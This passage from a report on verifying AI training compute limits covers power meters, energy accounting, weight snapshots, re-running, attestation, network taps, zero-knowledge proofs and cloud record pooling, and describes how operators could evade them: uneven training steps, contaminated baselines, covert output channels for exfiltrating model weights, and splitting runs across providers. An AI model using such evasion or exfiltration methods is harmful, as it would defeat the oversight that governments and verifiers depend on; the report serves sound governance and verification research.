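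The software raises an alarm when the best path scores above a threshold that only 1% of honest five-minute recordings exceed. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at every level of rhythm drift tested. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% when the meter averaged over a full second, because averaging for that long smooths away a once-a-second rhythm. Utility billing records would be useless for this because they usually cover 15 minutes or an hour at a time.

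A false-alarm rate of 1% still means about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute periods. To judge a whole run, Kimpson and colleagues combine the periods. For each one they calculate p, roughly the share of honest periods that score at least as high, and convert it into

e = 1 / (2√p)

They multiply these values together as the day goes on and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A suspicious period with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, and an ordinary one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.7. If honest periods are independent, the chance that an honest site ever sets off this alarm is at most one in a thousand.

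### What it costs to hide from the meter

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of hiding training, and only one hid it from the tracker in a large share of periods. This method made the training steps extremely uneven, and its strongest form hid 73% of five-minute periods. It worked much less well over longer observation, where the combined test caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would add little, because the test would probably never raise an alarm for 25 of the 26 runs, out of 200, that were still undetected after a day.

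Uneven steps also make a model learn less from the same amount of text. In a trial with a small model of 30 million parameters, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, and 81% more even after careful tuning. Another version of the strategy needed 267% more compute, and the test caught every run that used it within six hours.

With 93% more compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s would take 56 days instead of 29. That delay would be unattractive to a company racing its competitors. A patient government might well accept it, because even at the low estimate of algorithmic progress, 3× a year, about seven months of progress would offset the extra compute. The overhead could also be quite different at full scale, where nobody has measured it.

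A more basic limitation is that the meter detects a regular cycle of work, which other kinds of computing can also produce. When Kimpson and colleagues tested classifiers on simulated workloads that resemble training, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, the classifiers labelled at least 97% of them as training. A site that processes large batches of documents overnight might therefore trigger a false alarm. And where the rules allow some fine-tuning or small training runs, the cycle doesn't show whether a run is over the limit.

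### Comparing the work with the operator's declaration

The classifiers for the counters and the probe learn from examples of training, while the facility meter's software searches for a slowly drifting rhythm. A new disguise could defeat any of them. Kimpson tested a detector that needs no examples of training. The verifier records the current while a GPU does its declared work and later flags anything that doesn't match. To evade this detector, an operator would have to make hidden work resemble the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

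On one H200, with a small model of 168 million parameters, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. The detector also raised an alarm for undeclared non-AI work, which is correct if operators must declare all work.

The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate is very uncertain, since it comes from a single alarm and the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of the test.

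The method also depends on an honest initial recording. If the recording leaves out a permitted kind of work, the detector raises alarms whenever the GPU does that work, so the verifier soon notices. A recording that contains secret training is more dangerous, because the detector then raises no alarm when similar training happens later. In Kimpson's tests, contamination of about 5% in one part of the recording was enough to hide the hardest case.

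A verifier would therefore have to watch the recording being made. The recording should also span several days, because a detector based on a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Kimpson recommends periodically testing the detector with known training that closely resembles the declared work, since a detector can catch easily recognised training and still miss subtler cases.

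### Can total energy limit hidden work?

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier might hope to compare the electricity bill with the declared work and see whether anything is left over. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, worked out how much hidden work such a comparison could miss. They start from

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

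The meter measures only total energy use. On an NVIDIA A100, the energy per operation in 16-bit arithmetic ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. The verifier has to allow for an honest operator whose work is at the top of that range, so an operator whose work is at the bottom could use the difference for hidden work. The hidden work is also limited to what the chip could do in the time left over from its declared work.

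The table gives the most hidden work that could go unnoticed, as a share of everything the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. Each row adds to the ones above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% |
| Any hidden work costs as much energy as the language-model tasks tested | 7.1% |
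| The chip was in use the whole time, which narrows the overhead | 5.9% |

The top figure exceeds 100% because hidden work could use a faster 8-bit format. It is an upper limit that assumes every condition favours the operator at once. In a demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity, so the true limit for that row lies between 41% and 116%.

The limits in the lower rows can't be achieved yet. Running the declared work again helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed during the original job, and no deployable method can provide this yet. Without it, the limit on hidden work stays at around 100%. Even a 5.9% limit would allow a lot of hidden work at a large site. If the A100 figure carried over to 100,000 H100s, hidden work at that level could total 10^25 operations in about 20 days.

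Total energy is therefore a poor way to enforce a compute threshold. The once-a-second rhythm is more useful for detecting a training run, but it doesn't measure the run's size.

### Installing the sensors and collecting the readings

A cloud provider controls the machines it rents out, so it can read their counters today. An operator that owns its machines is harder to check. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections the hardware would need. The chip must deliver its readings by a route the operator's software can't alter. It must sign them with a built-in key, in a way that stops anyone from resending old ones. And it must confirm that nobody has changed the monitoring program. Chipmakers would have to build in these protections, and Kimpson and colleagues write that such protected routes do not exist yet.

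The verifier can own a current probe or a facility meter, but its staff still need access to the site to install it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that probes would need tamper protection and probably a continuous presence on site. Facility meters are far fewer and easier to guard, but they must cover every cable that brings power into the building. Batteries behind a meter could smooth the load it measures, and some sites may install them to protect the grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

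At an air-gapped site, inspectors could carry the readings out on a storage device, or the two sides could agree on a separate link that lets data out and nothing in. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects data from nuclear plants both in person and remotely. The amount of data depends heavily on the sensor. At two bytes per reading:

| Sensor | Who has to protect it | Data per day from a site with 10,000 GPUs |
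|---|---|---|
| Nine counters in each GPU, once a second | The chipmaker, through the hardware | 16 gigabytes |
| A probe on each GPU, 10 million readings a second | The verifier, on site | 17 million gigabytes |
| One facility meter, twice a second | The verifier, at the power supply | 0.3 megabytes |

A year of readings from the facility meter would fit on a cheap memory card, but the probes would need on-site computers to analyse their readings and keep only the results, unless they recorded only short samples. Operators would probably insist on such limits anyway, because research cited by Gargiulo and Kulp has used similar measurements to expose a model's design, its parameters and even users' text.

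Meter readings also have to be frequent. If inspectors came once a month, 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP between visits, and someone could copy the model elsewhere before the next reading.

### Reinforcement learning

None of these studies reports a test on reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap now that developers spend so much of their computing on it. In reinforcement learning, the model does inference while it attempts its tasks, and this often takes most of the computing. Minutes may pass between updates to the parameters.

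The closest evidence comes from tests that hid short bursts of training within inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule detected updates that took up about 1% of a recording, and Kimpson's detector picked up bursts of five seconds. Both results suggest that a probe could recognise reinforcement learning on a chip that does both inference and training. The facility meter would probably do worse. If updates took 30 seconds out of every five minutes, the training rhythm would appear in only about a tenth of the frames, which would bring the average score much closer to that of ordinary inference.

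Developers can also produce the attempts on one group of chips and update the parameters on another. A probe on a chip in the first group would record only inference, because the current is the same whether an answer goes to a customer or into a training program. If producing attempts took 80% of a run's computing, a verifier who counted only the chips that appeared to be training would miss that 80%. New York's compute total includes reinforcement learning, so the undercount could make a model that is over the threshold appear to be under it.

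To find the rest, the verifier would need evidence of where the answers go, or records of new parameters arriving at the chips that generate the answers. An air gap may help the verifier, because a site with no outside connection can't serve customers over the internet. Its operator would have to explain why thousands of chips were generating answers all day.

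## Proving what was trained without revealing it

An operator's logs would settle such questions, because they show which program ran on which chips, what data went in and where the answers went. But an inspector who read these records would learn much more than whether the operator had followed the rules. A rival could copy the weights and use the code and data to build its next model, and a government that uses AI for intelligence work would expose state secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less safe. The paper describes this tradeoff as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

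Researchers have tried to let operators prove what they trained without revealing their records. The operator gives the verifier something that makes later changes to its records detectable but doesn't disclose what they contain. The verifier later checks a few records at random, under conditions that reveal only the result of the check.

### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit's design from 2023 is the origin of most of this work. It runs as follows:

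1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, briefly pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The operator stores the copy, and the chip keeps a short fingerprint of it called a hash.
2. The operator also keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the training data in the order used, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints).
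3. Inspectors choose chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They check the serial number, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator supplies a transcript that accounts for it. The verifier checks that this training would have produced those weights, and that it complied with the rules.

A hash is a string, typically of 32 bytes, that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore commit to a record by giving a verifier its hash today, then produce the record next year, and the verifier can confirm that it hasn't changed. Hashing is decades old and takes little computation, but storing the originals is expensive because a single checkpoint may take up terabytes. A matching hash also doesn't show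 that a record is true, because the operator could have written a false one before hashing it.

Snapshots of the weights make it harder to fake a training transcript. The weights result from a particular sequence of data and settings, so an operator would struggle to invent a different training run that ended in exactly the same numbers. A snapshot that matches no transcript is itself a sign of cheating. The operator has to keep transcripts of small runs too, because a fragment of the weights doesn't show how long training lasted.

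### How many chips to inspect

If a share q of an operator's chips hold evidence of a violation, and inspectors examine n of them at random, then

probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of chips hold evidence and inspectors check 300 at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The number of checks needed for the same chance depends on the share of chips that hold evidence. If 100 chips do, inspectors need about 300 checks in a fleet of 10,000, but about 30,000 in a fleet of a million.

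Shavit worked out the numbers for training runs of different sizes. The table assumes an operator with 100,000 H100s, a run that lasts a year, one snapshot per chip every ten days, and a 90% chance of detection within a month of the run's end:

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s used | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 |
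| 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 771 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 |

In the third row, 314 chips are 0.31% of the fleet, and 95% of them take at least one snapshot in a month, so q is about 0.30%. The figures are conservative because they are based on chips training at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would occupy 785 chips, and about 300 inspections would be enough.

Catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors who could each check 1,000 chips a year. This would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Finding a smaller run, the size of GPT-3, would require inspecting about a quarter of all chips every year.

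These guarantees have two weaknesses. A snapshot taken before a run passes the legal limit can't prove a violation, so the calculation covers runs that reach twice the limit. The more serious weakness is that the sample comes from a list of known chips. If the violation took place on unlisted chips, q is zero, and no number of inspections will find it.

### Re-running part of the work

To find false records, the verifier repeats some of the training. Shavit builds on proof of learning, a method that other researchers proposed in 2021 for showing who had trained a model. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one, trains on the recorded data for k steps, and compares the result with the later one. The record passes if

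‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

where W is the recorded set of weights, W′ is the recomputed set, the bars measure the distance between them, and ε is a small tolerance.

Suppose the checkpoints divide a run of 10^25 FLOP into 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats ten. That takes 1% of the original compute, or about three days on 1,000 H100s. If half the segments were false, ten checks would almost certainly detect it. If 1% were false, the chance of detection would be only 10%, and raising it to 95% would require repeating 300 segments, or 30% of the original compute. Shavit expects operators to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, so in practice this method mainly detects large falsifications.

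The tolerance is needed because computers round numbers. If a machine keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that can vary between runs, so the results of two honest repetitions of the same training gradually diverge. A verifier who allows for these differences also lets a dishonest operator make some small changes undetected.

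Researchers have fooled early versions of proof of learning. Verifying a treaty is harder, because the operator knows the true record and might use more compute on a convincing fake than on the original run. Shavit suggests making operators commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what weights the chips will record. It isn't obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the model attempts its tasks. He left a reliable protocol as an open problem, and it still seems to be one.

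The rounding problem looks easier to solve than it did in 2023, at least for inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that inference already gives bit-for-bit identical results on the same hardware with the same software and batch size. It adds that DeepSeek has published software that achieves this in a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, proposes that operators log the few details that affect rounding so that a verifier can reproduce the arithmetic later, even on different hardware. Its author has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters.

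### Can the chip vouch for itself?

Snapshots are only as reliable as the firmware that takes them. The chip could confirm which firmware it is running by sending a signed attestation report, as GPUs already do for cloud customers. For verification, the report could also include hashes of the model, code and data.

This is the most mature technical method, because NVIDIA already sells chips that can do it. It takes roughly as much extra time as confidential computing, which adds 10 to 13% to 16-bit training on a single server. Baker and colleagues think that functions built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method.

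However, attestation was designed for customers who trust the chipmaker and want protection from their cloud provider. A treaty has to work against a state that owns the chips and can attack them in a laboratory. Shavit accepts that such an owner can defeat the chip's protections, so he wants inspectors to examine the chips physically. Most physical attacks leave damage that is hard to hide.

Rival states would also have to trust the manufacturer, and China has little reason to accept an American company's signature as proof of what American chips are doing. Inspecting the chips may not reveal tampering. According to *A system overview*, researchers have built malicious changes into a chip by altering only the distribution of chemical impurities, and such changes are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the whole structure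 of an advanced chip without destroying it.

Signed firmware can also fail through carelessness. Shavit cites NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for controlling chips this way, but in 2021 NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one of its cards.

New security features would take years to reach most of the world's chips. Shavit notes that, even on perfect hardware, the firmware has no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it does, some chips would have to be exempt from taking snapshots, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator agreed to have monitored.

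### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, so it doesn't rely on the chip at either end. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a version for data centres whose operator and verifier distrust each other:

1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world goes through a gateway. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, evens out the timing, and hashes the contents.
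2. Only the hashes go to the verifier, along an optical fibre. A simple glass splitter sends the operator a copy of the same light, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator stores the original traffic.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random. The operator produces the matching traffic inside a secure facility, which repeats the work that supposedly generated it.

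By the sampling formula, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is. On the paper's worst-case figures, 200,000 GPUs each writing 2,000 tokens a second, at about 200 bytes per token, would produce nearly 7 million gigabytes of data a day before compression. Cankaya and colleagues still consider storing this a negligible part of the cost of such a data centre.

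Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the upfront cost of taps is under 0.01% of the data centre's for its outside links, and about 0.2 to 1.5% for the links between chips.

A tap on the outside links makes it hard to send out the results of a hidden training run unnoticed, but doesn't stop the run itself. Taps between the chips could expose the run directly by recording the exchange of corrections that training depends on, but that traffic is so heavy that the verifier would have to sample it. Short connections often use copper cable, which a glass splitter can't tap. Cankaya expects suitable hardware to need help from manufacturers and take at least a year to reach production.

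Taps fail if data can leave by another route, such as a disk in someone's bag, so guards and searches have to cover the building. Data can also leave inside ordinary answers. If re-running allows some tolerance for rounding, an operator could use it to encode about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is serving customers at full capacity and that the operator controls every answer. Cankaya and colleagues call this channel the largest remaining leak by far, and reproducing the arithmetic exactly would largely close it.

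### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running requires somebody's computer to handle the secret data. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster" for this, and Harack and colleagues have developed the idea into a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard together. The operator brings in its records, and the computers check that they match its earlier hashes. The computers then repeat a sample of the work and test it against the rules, for example by adding up training compute or searching the training data for virus genomes. Neither party sees the data, and only the result leaves the data centre.

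The building can be small because it handles only samples. The difficulty is again finding computers that both sides trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have worked on the same problem for three decades, and according to *A system overview* they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One of their devices, CIVET, analyses radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

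*A system overview* suggests a design that doesn't need chips all parties trust. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each install their own computers in a sealed room, and all the computers would receive the same data. A result could leave only if their answers agreed. Each party could use fast commercial AI chips for the heavy work without fully trusting them. The chips would receive the inputs but not the answer the operator had declared, so a compromised chip couldn't simply return that answer.

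Even in a sealed room, a dishonest device can signal one bit to the outside by deliberately failing, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. They would also need a procedure for handling real faults, which *A system overview* leaves unresolved. If the verifier treats every software bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if the operator can blame every mismatch on a bug, the checks won't deter anyone.

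Putting a room inside each data centre would keep secret data on site, but every additional room is another place where it could leak. A few shared centres would be easier to guard, but operators would have to send them their most valuable files.

### Proofs that need no trusted computer

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator do all the work on its own machines. The operator commits to the model's weights, translates the calculation into equations that hold only if every step was correct, and produces a short proof that they hold. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights.

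*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups these proofs by what they certify. Some show that a particular model produced a particular answer. Others cover each step of training and are most practical for light fine-tuning, where only a small set of added parameters changes. A third group proves some property of the training or the finished model without checking all the arithmetic.

Even for inference, proving a computation takes far longer than running it. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. At 40% utilisation, the chip could process those tokens in under half a second, so the proof took about 1,900 times as long. If training carried the same overhead, proving a 29-day run on 10,000 H100s would take the same chips 150 years.

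Sampling makes inference proofs much more practical. At 803 seconds each, 300 proofs would take one A100 less than three days and would have a 95% chance of exposing an operator that misreported 1% of its work.

In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer proves how well a finished model predicts passages of text chosen by the auditor, and doesn't have to prove the training process. Proving the tested operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Checking took under half a second. These times don't depend on how long the training lasted, which is a great advantage, but for the same reason the proof can't show how much compute went into the model. The method would suit a rule about what models can do, but would be little use for enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

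Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so a proof would have to imitate a chip's rounding to reproduce its exact results. *A system overview* treats this as an open problem and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as its second choice. A proof about one model also doesn't rule out a second model that the operator never mentioned.

### Collecting the evidence by hand

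At an air-gapped site, the verifier receives nothing between visits. Most of these methods can still work, because the operator can commit to its records now and the verifier can question them later:

| Method | What inspectors do on a visit | Main difficulty at an air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Read the hashes stored on a sample of chips | Detecting any tampering since the last visit |
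| Re-running | Choose segments for a trusted cluster to repeat | Building the cluster on site or moving secret files to one |
| Attestation | Collect signed reports from the chips | Showing that the reports are recent and complete |
| Taps on outside links | Little, since there are no links | Disks that staff carry in and out |
| Taps between chips | Collect the stored hashes | Heavy traffic and copper cables |
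| Zero-knowledge proofs | Carry the proofs out | Work that the operator never declared |

Shavit's proposal allows for such sites: chips can keep their hashes in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, instead of sending them to a central server. At 32 bytes per hash and one snapshot every ten days, 10,000 chips would produce about 12 megabytes a year.

An air gap helps the verifier in one respect, because there are fewer ways to move a hidden model out of a site with no outside links. The drawback is that evidence has to wait for the next visit. Late evidence would deter an operator only while it still wants to appear compliant.

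Inspectors on site could also test a machine for hidden work. *A system overview* describes filling the machine's memory with random data, then requesting randomly chosen pieces of it within a tight deadline. A machine that had kept a model in memory would have no room for all the data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would take measurably longer. The test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips, and hours for their disks. Nobody has yet shown that such timing can reliably distinguish one server's memory from a neighbouring server's.

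### Prototypes in late 2026

Few of these systems exist as hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software at 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. They argue that existing equipment handles such speeds, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Cankaya recommends starting with a pilot that covers only inference, which involves much less traffic between machines than training.

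Other groups are working on separate parts. The engineering firm Amodo Design is studying how to tap fast optical links and has begun experiments on wiping memory. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures that protect AI hardware from tampering. Interest in these methods is growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, initiated a smaller workshop on preparing for treaties, described in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*.

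Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought monitoring equipment outside the chips might take only months of focused work. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. They note that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner. The work so far, which consists of a simulation, some small demonstrations and a few workshops, falls well short of the effort that the five-year estimate assumes.

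## Rented cloud computing and training runs split between providers

A rival's private data centre is hard to check partly because no neutral party stands between the operator and the verifier. A developer that rents its chips is easier to check because the cloud provider owns the machines and already keeps detailed records for billing.

### What a provider knows without reading anything

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what providers record from published privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers:

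| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, network address | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips rented, and hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
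| Code, training data and settings | No | Providers don't normally look |

The rental record is the most useful of these, because a customer can give a false name but can't use 10,000 chips while paying for 1,000. The record puts a ceiling on training compute even when the work is encrypted. At 40% utilisation, a customer needs about 32,500 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and very few customers rent that many. (Heim and colleagues say about 60,000 at 34% utilisation, but by the time formula that many would reach 1.6 × 10^26.)

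Network layout also helps show which machines are training together, because two groups without a fast link between them are unlikely to be working on the same model if ordinary training methods are used. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving, which helps them distinguish a training run from a service that answers public requests all day.

*Workload Intelligence* (Huang, Parayil and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. It describes cloud workloads as "largely opaque" to the platform, which typically learns only what type of virtual machine the customer has chosen. This is compatible with the account by Heim and colleagues, because it concerns what customers tell the platform, while theirs concerns what a provider can measure on its own hardware. But a provider with these measurements may not have software that turns them into a judgement about training.

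### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use cloud providers as they use banks, which identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. Providers would protect models from theft and have three other jobs.

As *record keepers*, cloud providers would record each large customer's identity and usage, and hand over these records in response to a warrant, or routinely if the law required it for the largest runs. As *verifiers*, they would ask what a big job was for and compare the answer with their measurements. For example, if a customer said it had trained several small models and not one large one, the provider would check whether the pattern of use fitted. As *enforcers*, they could refuse to supply enough chips for a very large run until the developer proved it had notified the government.

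Cutting off a customer's account is easy. Blocking one particular model is not, because the provider can't see which model a customer is running.

In response to privacy objections, Heim and colleagues argue that the scheme would cover only the few companies able to train the most advanced models, and that privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR protect individuals much more strictly than companies. They also want providers to keep most records private unless an authority has grounds to request them.

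Regulation might also strengthen the biggest cloud companies, whose ties to AI developers have already drawn the attention of American and British competition authorities. Heim and colleagues expect the effect to be small, because the rules would apply only to providers with very large clusters and to jobs costing tens of millions of dollars or more. These limits address the worry about costs for small firms but do less about conflicts of interest. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, which rents Amazon's chips. Heim and colleagues insist that a company can't escape the rules by calling its use internal, but the company would then be reporting on itself, so an outsider would have to audit it.

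Customers could also move to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential but leave the legal details to others.

### Splitting a run as depositors split cash

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Someone with $45,000 might deposit $9,000 in each of five banks to avoid this routine report. This is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986, even when the money was earned honestly.

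Compute structuring is the same idea applied to a training run. The developer divides the work among providers or accounts so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Suppose that providers must report any customer who uses 10^26 FLOP, and that a developer divides a run of exactly that size equally. At 40% utilisation, each provider would see:

| Number of providers | Compute at each (FLOP) | H100s at each if the run takes 90 days | H100s at each if it takes 18 months |
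|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 32,500 | 5,300 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 16,200 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^25 | 6,500 | 1,070 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 3,250 | 530 |

With two or more providers, none of them has anything to report.

A bank's duty to report a transaction depends on its size, but the AI laws of Europe, California and New York count all the compute that went into a model, wherever the developer used it. Splitting a run between five clouds therefore doesn't take the developer below those thresholds, but it does leave no outsider with a record showing that the developer crossed them if it fails to report.

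Splitting a training run between providers also leaves a link between them, unlike splitting deposits between banks, because the parts of the run have to end up in the same model. If the providers work one after another, the partly trained model must move between them, and if they work at the same time, their machines must exchange updates.

### Can pooled records expose a split run?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the detection of such splitting as an open challenge. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that a fairly simple procedure would do it:

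1. Each provider confirms who the customer is and asks what the job is for.
2. It compares the job's total compute, its rate of computing and the speed of the links between machines with three limits. A job over all three counts as training, and a job over any one of them as potentially training.
3. Someone adds up each customer's flagged jobs across all providers. The sum includes jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
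4. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined rate is too high, an inspector takes a closer look at the customer.

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging individual jobs of 10^24 or more, since many smaller jobs can add up to one large run. All the jobs in the table above are well over 10^24, and together they add up to the full 10^26.

The limit on the rate would expose some split runs even if providers didn't pool their records. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer who stayed under it would need three or four years to train a leading model, by which time the field would have advanced. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over four years, the limit would be about 2,000 H100s. Every provider in the 90-day column of the table sees more chips than that and could report the run on its own. But an 18-month run, the longest that Seferis and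 Fist think a developer would accept, would use only about 1,070 chips at each provider if split five ways, and could be detected only from the pooled records.

Fake activity can make training look like something else, but it can only add to the compute a customer uses, so a disguised job would still be large enough for step 2 to flag. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the whole defence fails if customers can pass off training as other work. That risk seems to arise after flagging, when somebody has to tell the disguised job apart from all the large jobs that really are inference.

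The low limits would lead to many extra inspections. A customer reaches 10^24 FLOP by running just 80 H100s for a year, and companies that serve popular models use far more than 2,000. Seferis and Fist consider the extra inspections acceptable because few companies can afford to train a leading model. However, they did not test the procedure on real cloud records, and they give no false-alarm rate. The low limits also weaken Heim and colleagues' reply to privacy concerns, since a scheme that can catch split runs has to monitor many customers who could never train a leading model by themselves.

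### What the pooling needs

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers in the world can host the training of a leading model. That may be true of a whole run, but a developer who splits a run needs only some of the chips from each provider, and many more companies can supply 3,000 chips than 30,000. The pooled total omits the computing done at any provider that doesn't report. If two of the five providers in the example don't report, the pooled records show 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

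The providers must also recognise when they are serving the same customer. Seferis and Fist suggest that they exchange customer codes instead of legal names, which protects privacy but works only if each company has the same code at every provider. A developer that rents through several subsidiaries would appear as several small customers. To address this problem, banks look for the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls an account, and Heim and colleagues think similar checks could be justified for the few very large cloud customers. Such checks are slow and costly, and a government that wanted to hide a project could probably produce convincing paperwork.

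Providers also need to keep their records in common units. If one counts chip-hours and another counts operations, they can't simply add their figures together, especially when some chips run in 8-bit arithmetic. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without reading any code or data. Providers would have to keep these totals for at least as long as a run might last, which Seferis and Fist assume is 18 months.

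Finally, someone has to hold the pooled data. Cloud companies are competitors and would be reluctant to show one another their biggest customers, so a regulator is a more natural choice. Seferis and Fist think that providers could start by exchanging information voluntarily, and that the main obstacle is political because the United States, the European Union and China would all have to take part.

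Kryś and colleagues are less hopeful. They think new training methods that let machines exchange data less often have made splitting a run in parallel much more practical. They also think work on identifying customers and monitoring their jobs is too slow to keep up. They don't claim to know how likely developers are to try splitting a run this way.

Seferis and Fist write that their method would fail in one similar case, when the parts of a training run hardly communicate. A developer might train components of a model independently and combine them at the end. Researchers have done this only at scales far below those of the leading models. Seferis and Fist say that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave enough traffic to notice, because ordinary training produces so much.

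### What the law requires of providers

No country is known to run a pool like this. American law does not yet seem to include even the first component, a general duty to know who is renting the chips.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained very large models. Critics said the identity checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and drive business to foreign competitors. The rule did not cover American customers, and it gave the government no power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later prove dangerous.

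The reporting of training runs was based on President Biden's order, which has since been rescinded. The identity checks were also based on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still go ahead with them. It does not appear to have issued a final rule.

Congress has focused on China. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, but the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them did not treat renting out those chips over the internet as an export. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, cited in Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, found that the Shanghai company INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 restricted NVIDIA chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The contract was worth around $100 million, and the Indonesian operator reportedly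 bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. By NVIDIA's specifications, each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 50 days.

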